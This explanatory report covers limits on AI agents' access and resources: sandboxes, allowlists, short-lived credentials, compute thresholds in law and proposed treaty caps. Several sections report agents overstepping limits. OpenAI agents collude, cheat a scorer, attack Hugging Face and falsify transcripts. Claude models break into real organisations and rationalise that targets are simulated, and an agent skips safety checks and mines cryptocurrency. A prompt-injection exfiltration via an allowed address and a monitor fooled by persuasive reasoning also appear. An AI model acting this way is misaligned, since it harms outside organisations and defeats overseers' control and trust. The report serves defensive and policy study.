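Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, uses the same two factors. Anthropic believes that training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood of failure, while the blast radius keeps growing as agents gain abilities and access. A year earlier, it would have refused to give its model Claude enough access to take down an internal service. That access is now routine because it makes Anthropic's developers more productive. But in April 2026, it judged the blast radius of one model, Claude Mythos Preview, too large for release.

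### Least privilege and quotas

The usual way to limit the damage an agent can cause is least privilege, which means giving it only the access it needs. The table gives invented examples of how a company might do this.

| Limit | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The agent may read one folder | Misuse of anything in the folder |
| Short-lived credentials | A password expires after 15 minutes | Harm done within 15 minutes |
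| Network allowlist | The agent may contact three addresses and no others | Everything a visitor can do at those addresses |
| Time limit | The task ends after an hour | Fast damage, such as deleting files |
| Compute quota | The agent may use two processors | Computing power it obtains elsewhere |
| Spending limit | The agent may spend $100 a day | Harm that costs nothing |

*The Family of “Least X” Principles*, an online guide for designers from the Delegation Risk Framework, extends the rule to operations, memory, running time and network bandwidth. It recommends starting each component on a tiny budget and requiring a reason for every increase. It also argues that tight time limits make deception harder, because keeping up a consistent lie takes computation. Such limits may hinder elaborate deception, but they would not prevent a short lie, which takes no longer to write than a true sentence.

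### The same agent with read and write access

Suppose an online shop has a database of 200,000 past orders, worth an average of $40 each. It asks an agent to find the late deliveries and arrange refunds.

With read-only access, the agent can list refunds for an employee to pay. A mistake in the list costs nothing until the employee acts on it. With write access, the agent can pay the refunds itself, and one wrong condition in a command could refund every order, costing $8 million. The agent could also erase the records.

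As a middle option, the shop could let the agent pay up to 50 refunds a day of up to $100 each, but not let it delete anything. The agent could then lose at most $5,000 a day, or $15,000 between checks if staff check the account every third day. But if 600 customers are owed a refund, the last of them will wait 12 days.

Anthropic draws the same contrast: companies can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more broadly than one that can change live data. But an agent that can only read can still do harm. If the shop's agent can send anything out, it can leak 200,000 customers' addresses. If the database contains a password for the payment system, the agent may gain the write access that the shop withheld. A read-only rule therefore also needs a limit on outgoing traffic.

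### Anthropic's experience with approvals

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs on the user's own computer. At first it could read files freely but had to ask the user before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But Anthropic found that people paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them, a problem that appeared within weeks.

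Anthropic then added a sandbox in which the agent can work without asking for permission. Inside it, Claude can read files and change those in its workspace, but it has no network access by default. The number of permission prompts fell by 84%. The figures don't show whether users read the remaining prompts more carefully, which partly determines how much safer they are. The sandbox helps either way, because it blocks network access even when nobody is paying attention.

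A later feature, auto mode, hands many of the remaining approvals to a classifier, a second model that judges each command. It blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent does more than the user wanted. If an agent issued 10,000 commands, 10 of them overeager, auto mode would block about 40 harmless commands and 8 overeager ones, and miss the other 2. The blocks would interrupt little of the user's work, but about five in six would be false alarms, which could teach people to override them.

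The drawbacks of stronger isolation are harder to express as a percentage. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, is meant for people who may not be able to judge a computer command, so Anthropic ran it in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that could access only the folders the user had chosen. Whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working, so Anthropic moved the agent's reasoning outside it and kept only code execution inside. The virtual machine also hid the agent from customers' security software. Customers' administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but these don't replace live monitoring.

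The agent on Anthropic's website, claude.ai, runs code in a temporary workspace on Anthropic's servers, so it can do the least damage of the three products. But it can't reach the files on a user's computer or keep its workspace between sessions.

### What an allowed address allows

A failure at Anthropic shows why a limit on access can work where a model's judgment doesn't. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a set of routine-looking instructions, including one to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, whom the model is supposed to trust, so its safeguards had nothing unusual to detect. A closed network would have blocked the message regardless of anyone's intent.

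In the other case, the network limit itself was too loose. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so Anthropic put the servers' address on the allowlist. That address also accepts file uploads from any customer. An outside party reported that hidden instructions in a document could make Claude upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The filter let the files through because their destination was an approved address.

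Anthropic concluded that allowing an agent to reach an address lets it use every function available there. An allowlist of only three addresses still gives an agent 150 ways to act if each address offers 50 functions. Anthropic now lets Cowork's requests through to one such address only if they belong to the user's own session.

Anthropic found that, across its products, widely used security components held up and its own additions failed. This is a good reason to prefer tools that attackers have spent years testing. It is weaker evidence that the standard tools are sound, because a company can list only the failures that somebody noticed.

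### Microsoft's experience with an agent that runs servers

Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in companies' cloud services. In August 2026, after a year of running it, Microsoft engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal described four failures that changed its design, none of which involved an attacker.

- When a temporary credential expired during a test, the agent got a researcher to log in, then saved the new credentials for later use.
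- The agent had no tool for reading images, so it sent a test screenshot to a free service on the public internet.
- It found a customer's secret in some code, repeated it in a report and kept a copy in its memory, marked as off limits.
- It had to make five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third, and the agent shut the machine down anyway because the situation resembled an earlier one.

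The agent accumulated permissions in the first case and sensitive data in the third, though it was only trying to do its job. The screenshot and the saved secret also show that a read-only rule achieves little on its own, since neither required permission to change a customer's systems.

Microsoft responded by moving the controls out of the agent's reach. The agent's code now runs in a virtual machine that holds stand-ins instead of real credentials, and a thief who copied a stand-in would get nothing useful. When a tool needs to log in, a gateway outside the machine supplies a credential that works for one request, to one destination, for one operation. By contrast, an agent that makes ten requests a minute could use an ordinary one-hour credential 600 times, for anything the credential allows.

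The agent may read without approval, needs approval for every change, and cannot delete anything. It can also borrow permissions temporarily. According to Microsoft's documentation, only an administrator of the agent can lend them, and the action still fails if that administrator lacks the necessary rights.

Anthropic's 93% is a reason to worry about this arrangement, because administrators who approve many changes may also stop reading them. Mehta and Agarwal object instead that a person who approves every action is still operating the system "one click at a time". They are building a guard that would weigh the operation, its target and the evidence for it, and let low-risk changes through. They describe this as the least settled part of the design. They also recently closed two gaps. One let the agent perform a blocked action through another tool, and the other let an outside tool gain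 new functions after Microsoft had approved it.

Neither company's account measures how over-privileged its agents are, but a company could work this out from its logs. If an agent has 40 permissions and uses 6 of them in a month, the other 34 are candidates for removal. Some of these may be for rare emergencies, so the company would also need a quick way to restore them, such as Microsoft's temporary permissions.

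### The Hugging Face break-in

The most serious incidents of 2026 happened while companies were testing agents' hacking skills. In July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of hidden data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. A report published by the evaluator METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs what happened instead.

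Some tasks were impossible because the flaw an agent had to exploit turned out not to be exploitable. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found a way to leave messages for other agents. Over about five days, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they believed that the automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way, so they set out to deceive or tamper with it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never implemented the check that the agents expected, so they did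 not need the attack even to cheat.

The agents mainly gained one another's help, which let them achieve things that none could have achieved alone. One agent organised much of the work and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and could trace work received by 9 of them back to that agent. Some agents took part in experiments that might make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group.

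This is a weakness of quotas for individual agents. The 70,000 messages and files come to about 58 for each agent, or 12 a day, so a generous cap on each agent's messages would have stopped few of them. The danger came from the total number of agents in contact with each other. If OpenAI had kept the agents in separate groups of 20, with no shared service between groups, no agent could have recruited more than 19 others.

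The agents overcame the isolation that was in place here. They were trying to get a passing score, and gathered helpers, information and access because these seemed useful. They don't seem to have sought computing power or access for its own sake. Instrumental convergence predicts this behaviour, which also fits the laboratory tests in which models broke rules most often when the official route was blocked.

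The agents also learned to falsify records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. A company that uses an agent's transcript to check whether the agent stayed within a limit should therefore store the transcript where the agent can't alter it.

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand very long transcripts to examine, so they relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, for much of the analysis. They also lacked a small part of the messages from the agents they were investigating. OpenAI could remove confidential information before publication, but the investigators stand by their conclusions.

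### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case, from January. All four happened in exercises that one outside partner had built. In each exercise, Claude was told to retrieve a flag from a fictional target and that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access.

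OpenAI's agents had escaped through a previously unknown vulnerability, whereas Claude used a connection somebody had left open. The models responded in different ways to signs that they had reached real systems.

| Model | What it gained | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Access to outside organisations' systems | Broke in after it was unable to abort the task |
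| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company's credentials and access to several hundred rows of its data | Recognised the company as real but carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Accounts with an email provider and a software repository, and a security company's credentials | Persuaded itself that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Access to one company's application | Stopped |

The Mythos 5 case comes closest to a chain of resource-gathering. The model was trying to publish a malicious software package that its fictional target would install. It needed an account to publish, an email address to open the account, and a phone number to get the email address. The phone number cost money, so Mythos 5 tried to use payment credentials and to find cryptocurrency. These attempts failed, so it found a free email provider and published the package. Fifteen real systems installed it in about an hour.

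Mythos 5 had no money and failed to obtain any, so it was in effect under a spending limit of zero, yet the attack went ahead because it required no spending. A spending limit can only stop plans that need money. A time limit might have done more. The runs in the four incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so an eight-hour limit would have cut all of them short, though some of the harm may have come earlier. Such a limit would also have prevented Anthropic from measuring what its models can do over longer periods, which was part of the purpose.

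In July, Anthropic thought these incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, but its September assessment was more critical. Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, and the model mostly carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model may have stopped only by luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

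The biased reasoning also affected monitoring. A new system that Anthropic was testing, which reviews models' reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's account of a simulation was persuasive. Other monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the attack. A closed network would not have depended on anyone's interpretation, and Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

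None of the four models seems to have sought resources for their own sake. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reached the same conclusion about both companies' agents. This is somewhat reassuring about the models' motives, but they still took credentials belonging to other organisations.

### Deliberate access, and its withdrawal

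In another case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access while testing its hacking skills, which was the institute's standard practice at the time. The only limit was on what the model was supposed to do with that access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer enables internet access by default in these tests.

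Milder cases followed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, groups them into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- getting around the limits of the tool that Claude uses to fetch web pages.

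Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal effect and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. But they are more relevant to accumulation limits, because in the last two categories Claude got around a restriction on what it could obtain. Some of these cases also came from Anthropic's everyday use of the model, while the break-ins all came from hacking exercises.

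Anthropic then cut off access to the live web in its internal evaluations, Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Europa Press reported in *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) that the measure would last until the company can guarantee control of its agents. Anthropic had already announced other changes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), including requirements for outside partners that test unreleased models without the usual safeguards against hacking.

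Cutting the connection is simple and hard to get around, but it makes the tests less realistic. Customers will use these agents on the live web, and a model may behave differently on a copy of it. Anthropic encountered this problem in a simulated replication of the Mythos 5 case. Two newer models took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, but only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the result implies for real systems.

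### Mining cryptocurrency at Alibaba

Alibaba's technical report on ROME, a coding agent, describes the case that looks most like an agent seeking resources for their own sake. During reinforcement learning, Alibaba's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The researchers compared the times of the alerts with their training records and traced the traffic to the agent's actions. Among other things, the agent had diverted graphics processors from training to mining cryptocurrency, which nobody had asked it to do and its tasks did not require.

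Here the firewall's alerts revealed that the agent was operating outside the limits its sandbox should have set. If the coding tasks did not need graphics processors, applying least privilege would have denied the agent access to them.

The case fits the theory well because mining turns computing power into money, which is useful for almost any goal, but it is weak evidence about motive. An agent that explores at random during training, or repeats commands from its training data, could start a mining program without having any use for the money. Knowing who would have received the coins and whether the agent ever tried to spend them would help tell these explanations apart.

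### How often limits fail

Case reports show that a failure is possible but give little evidence of how common it is. In the UK institute's tests, the model took an unsanctioned action in 21% of runs. In Anthropic's first search, 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, involved break-ins to real systems. The two rates differ by a factor of nearly 5,000, mostly because the institute tested one model with open internet access and counted any unsanctioned action, while Anthropic searched runs from many evaluations and counted only break-ins. The 21% is also uncertain because it comes from only 43 runs, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%.

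Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe. The four incidents involved seven runs, or one in 69 million. But most of those transcripts probably gave the model no chance to reach the internet. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review because they showed signs of internet access, and the rate among these is one in 1.3 million. This group still includes both hacking exercises and ordinary work.

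The number of known incidents also depends on whether companies search their records for them, and how well. Two of the organisations that Claude broke into had not noticed until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident. The break-ins also reveal little about ordinary use, because the models had been told to attack something and ran without the usual safeguards against hacking.

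The record also leaves out cases where limits worked. If a firewall stops 999 attempts out of 1,000, only the one that succeeds is likely to become a case report. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, and it wants companies to log agents' misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious cases. Calculating a failure rate would also require logging the attempts that a limit stopped and the number of runs in which an agent had the chance to overstep.

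## The record of legal limits on computing power

A large training run is hard to hide because it uses thousands of expensive chips for weeks and can draw as much electricity as a town. Lawmakers have therefore used the amount of computing power spent on training to decide which models need extra rules, and several proposals would cap that amount.

### Why lawmakers count compute

Developers can estimate a language model's training compute before they start. For each token of text, each parameter takes part in about six operations: two while the model predicts the next token, and four while the training program works out how to correct it. The total is therefore

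training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Developers can calculate from a formula that training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. No comparable formula predicts the model's ability to break into a server, so they can measure it only after training.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this in a personal capacity, points out that the most advanced chips depend on a few companies, such as ASML, which makes the machines that print them, and TSMC, which manufactures them. The chips are specialised, and AI companies mostly keep them in large data centres. Data and algorithms are much harder to control because anyone who has them can copy them.

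Training compute doesn't include the compute used to run a model, so it is the same whether a company runs one copy or a million. For an agent that gathers resources, the number of copies may matter more than training compute.

### Thresholds in force

The table shows the main compute thresholds that lawmakers have adopted, including one that no longer applies.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status |
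|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish safety information about new models, report critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish risk management documents, report incidents | Takes effect in January 2027 |
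| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Report training plans, security measures and test results to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |

None of these is a cap. A company may train a model of any size if it carries out the duties.

Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission must publish a list of the models that pose systemic risk. A lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP helps determine which models count as general-purpose, according to the law firm Steptoe. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*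 lists the lighter duties for those models, such as technical documentation and a summary of the training content.

The EU threshold is harder to evade than the American threshold for toxic chemicals, where a plant can leave the programme by cutting its stock by 2%. The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if it judges the model equally capable, so a developer that stops at 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP isn't necessarily exempt. Splitting training into stages doesn't avoid the threshold either, because the Act counts cumulative compute. But designation works only if officials notice the model and have the expertise to assess it.

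California applies its strictest requirements to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state summaries of their risk assessments for internal model use, which matters because the worst incidents of 2026 happened before release.

New York moved closer to California's approach. The RAISE Act originally covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. These two thresholds are roughly equivalent. An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and training typically achieves about 40% of that. At this rate, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost $139 million at $2 per chip-hour.

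The final version keeps California's definition of a frontier model but uses revenue to decide which developers count as large. A start-up that has raised billions but sells very little could therefore avoid the heaviest duties, however much compute it uses. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's penalties are at most $1 million per violation, less than 1% of the cost of the training run in the example above. European fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million.

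Governor Hochul signed the final RAISE Act in March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules, so New York could tighten some of the requirements without a new law.

Before any of these laws took effect, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and on computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³ operations. The largest version of Evo 2, the DNA model described earlier, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters, so the formula gives about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or 22 times that threshold. But President Trump revoked the order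 in January 2025, weeks before the Arc Institute released Evo 2, and no federal law replaced its thresholds.

### Enforcement in Europe since August 2026

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It has few people to do this, with 36 staff in the evaluation unit in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cited a figure of about 40 for the AI safety unit in October.

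The first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules came after agents broke out of OpenAI's and Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reported that on 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could, in extreme cases, withdraw or even recall a model. The Commission's AI Office then asked both companies for information, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described as an investigation. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that by early December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and that formal proceedings could open that month or in January.

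The Commission may have trouble applying the Act to these incidents. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers what happened. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption applies, the EU's rules are weakest while a developer is finding out what a new model can do.

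It is also unclear how much a developer must do to reduce its risks. Companies that follow an official EU standard are presumed to comply with the Act. But as of October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested a standard for general-purpose models, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament keeps up to date. Instead, the Commission points companies to a code of practice, which doesn't carry the same presumption.

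None of this enforcement concerns the compute threshold itself. OpenAI and Anthropic are the kind of developer the threshold was meant to catch, so their cases provide little evidence about whether a company close to 10²⁵ FLOP would report its compute honestly. At best, the threshold has given a small office a short list of companies to watch, and it is still uncertain what the office can make those companies do.

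### Proposals for a cap

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes capping the computing power used to train AI systems at 10²⁷ FLOP and the computing power used to run them at 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Existing laws do not cover the computing power used to run AI systems. Aguirre's cap on it equals about 100,000 H100s at full speed, which could perform 10²⁷ operations in 116 days. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he argues that AI would remain an enormous industry under such caps because companies would put their resources into making smaller systems better and more specialised.

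A cap on running compute must define what counts as a single system. Ten systems that each run at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s could work together as closely as the agents that attacked Hugging Face. If regulators count them separately, each is well within the cap, although together they use all of it.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose much stricter limits. The authors work at MIRI, the institute where Taylor designed the quantilizer. Their draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, has three main numbers:

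- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP requires approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored site.

The treaty's training cap is below the amount of computation used to train some models that anyone can already download. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Both are under the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but the treaty would forbid anyone to train another model at that scale. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities, and they consider a cap that is too high far worse than one that is too low.

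The limit on chips is meant to make secret training slow. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second at full speed, so they would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The table uses a more realistic rate of 40% of full speed.

| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 1,600 | 4 hours | 18 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours |

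Sixteen chips would need about five years to reach the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which is long enough to discourage most people, but the table also shows three weaknesses. First, a group with 16 unmonitored chips could pass the 10²² FLOP threshold in under three weeks without the required approval. Second, 100 such groups could train a model together over the internet. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the 1,600 chips would cost about $50 million. Even if slow connections wasted half the chips' time, the groups would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about five weeks. Third, a government that expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 chips could break the cap the same day.

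The times in the table would also be about half as long if the developer used a less precise number format, because an H100 runs twice as fast with it.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger that a country could suddenly break out of the limits. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them would give other countries a decade or more to respond, but it would also take away AI services people already use. They chose to keep the chips and rely on inspections, with sanctions and stronger measures against any country that breaks the rules.

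The draft treaty would also restrict research on better algorithms, since these reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. These measures would be far more intrusive than counting chips and probably less reliable, because a researcher can work on an idea without leaving a trace an inspector could find.

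Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist. Other proposals define what they forbid without using compute. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and agreed on several red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should "unduly increase its power and influence". This comes closer to the purpose of accumulation limits than any threshold in force, but an inspector would need to know how much is undue. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It has not become law. Regulators can count compute before training begins, but they may be able to identify a precursor trait only by testing an existing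 model.

### Checking who has the chips

A country has little reason to obey a cap if it thinks its rival is breaking the cap. Carlsmith argues that the country may want to obey if its rival does, which makes the situation more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma. In one of Carlsmith's examples, the risk of extinction is 50% if the country rushes to build superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

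Suppose your government values its own dominance at 1, extinction at 0, and a future shared with its rival at v. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.9v, so holding back is better if v is more than about 0.56. If the rival rushes, your government does better by rushing too. Both sides can therefore settle on restraint, but only if each values a shared future highly enough and believes the other is holding back. Carlsmith also warns that a government that doesn't believe in the risk may rush whatever its rival does.

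Inspections can supply some of that confidence. The first step is a registry of chips. New chips are fairly easy to register because few factories make them. Chips already sold are harder to find, so Scher and colleagues propose combining sales records, compulsory reporting, data on electricity use, tips from whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. They reject tracking only new chips because the risk depends on how many chips are unmonitored, even if these are a small share of the world's total.

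Inspectors can check a random sample of registered chips instead of all of them. If they check 1% each month, each month's sample has a more than 99.99% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) of including at least one chip from a secret training run on 1,000 chips. For a run on 16 chips, the chance is only about 15%, which is one reason to set a limit on chips as well as on training. The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise forbidden training when they see it, and it doesn't apply to chips missing from the registry. Undeclared items were the main problem in nuclear inspections too.

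Chips could also do some of the reporting themselves. Carlsmith lists several methods that Aguirre has discussed, including location checks and metering. A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a coded question and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer, unless someone copies the chip's secret key to another machine near the server.

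With metering, a chip stops after a set number of operations unless it receives a new code. A licence for 10²¹ operations would last an H100 about 12 days at full speed. Of all the methods in this section, metering comes closest to limiting what an AI system can accumulate. An agent that had taken over the chips would still have to obtain new codes or defeat the meter, whereas the laws on training compute apply only to developers.

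These methods are not ready to replace inspectors. Scher and colleagues say remote checks are at an early stage and expect owners could evade them, for example by refusing to update a chip's software. They propose giving inspectors continuous physical access at first and developing tamper-resistant hardware so that fewer visits are needed later.

### What smuggling reveals

American export controls are the best evidence of how well governments can control chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of chips that were very fast and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800, which exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, and later the H800, a version of the H100 modified in a similar way. The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s to train the model on which it built R1. The United States tightened the rule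 a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip to comply. Chemical companies respond to thresholds similarly, but Nvidia's chips were legal and the government could count them.

Smuggled chips are harder to count. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If all the chips were as fast as H100s and in one place, 10,000 could reach the draft treaty's training cap in about three days, and 140,000 in about five hours.

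Prosecutors have stopped only a small part of this trade. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The smugglers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. If each chip sold for about $31,000, the network handled roughly 5,000 chips, less than 4% of the median estimate for 2024.

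This leakage would be far too large for a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. It matters less for a rule that aims only to slow a rival down, since smuggled chips are costly, come without the maker's support and are hard to assemble into one large cluster. Leakage may also be smaller under the treaty, because China would have agreed to the limit and would be looking for hidden chips itself. So far, China's government has wanted its companies to have these chips, so American officials have had to police the trade without its help.

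But governments can also relax a limit. The controls had covered Nvidia's H200 chip, and smugglers had been selling it illegally. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the chip to approved customers in China if the United States received 25% of the revenue.

### Who enforces the cap

Carlsmith supports serious efforts to restrain AI development but worries that they could concentrate power. That risk is smaller within a country. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and an AI regulator could likewise judge whether a company's next model was safe without owning one. It could also keep each company's secrets from the others.

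It would be difficult for a neutral body to do this between rival countries. To decide whether an American laboratory may go ahead, international inspectors would need to study its most sensitive methods. If some inspectors were from China, or secretly worked for it, the United States would expect those methods to leak. China would have the same worry about inspectors linked to the United States. The countries could avoid this problem by sharing everything in one joint project, or one country could become powerful enough to impose the rules on the rest, but either would concentrate control of the most advanced AI. Forbidding all progress would avoid the need to judge new models, but Carlsmith considers this harder to sustain and less likely to win support.

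Carlsmith also worries that a cap could help authoritarian countries catch up with democracies, and that the surveillance needed to stop secret research on algorithms would be frightening in itself. Metered chips add another risk, because whoever issues the codes could switch off a rival's data centres.

Scher and colleagues reply that the current race concentrates power even more. If a company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would command it, with little public oversight. This reply is strong if someone is likely to build such a system, but weaker if progress stalls or many companies reach the same level together, because the cap would then have created a powerful enforcer to prevent a concentration of power that was not going to happen.

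They also point out that the United States already inspects nuclear facilities, controls exports and conducts extensive surveillance. This shows that governments can exercise such powers, but not that they use them well. Aguirre recommends ways to spread the benefits of AI, such as publicly owned AI, payments to the people whose data trained the models, and a public fund that holds shares in AI companies. These measures would make the owners of AI less dominant but wouldn't restrain the people who enforce the cap.

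Restricting the enforcers directly seems more promising. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring openness, and setting an expiry date for the enforcers' powers. The draft treaty would divide oversight very little at first, since its executive council would have only two initial members, the United States and China. The thresholds could change after the treaty took effect, so the two countries could agree to raise the cap when it suited them both, unless other members had a vote.

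How long a cap has to last affects how dangerous its enforcers become. Scher and colleagues want to be able to halt progress for decades. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could enforce a limit on compute for at least a few years, but doubts it would hold for decades while algorithms keep improving.

A cap also delays whatever benefits safe AI would bring. Carlsmith roughly estimates that about 0.75% of people die each year, and that humanity faces a yearly risk of perhaps 0.1% from catastrophes unrelated to AI. Even if safe superintelligence could eliminate both, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on the weight given to future generations. The first few years of safety research could plausibly achieve this, but later years might not. An expiry date would suit that pattern and make it harder for the enforcers to hold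 on to their power, but it could also end the cap before anyone had made AI safe.

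## Measurements of how fixed limits loosen

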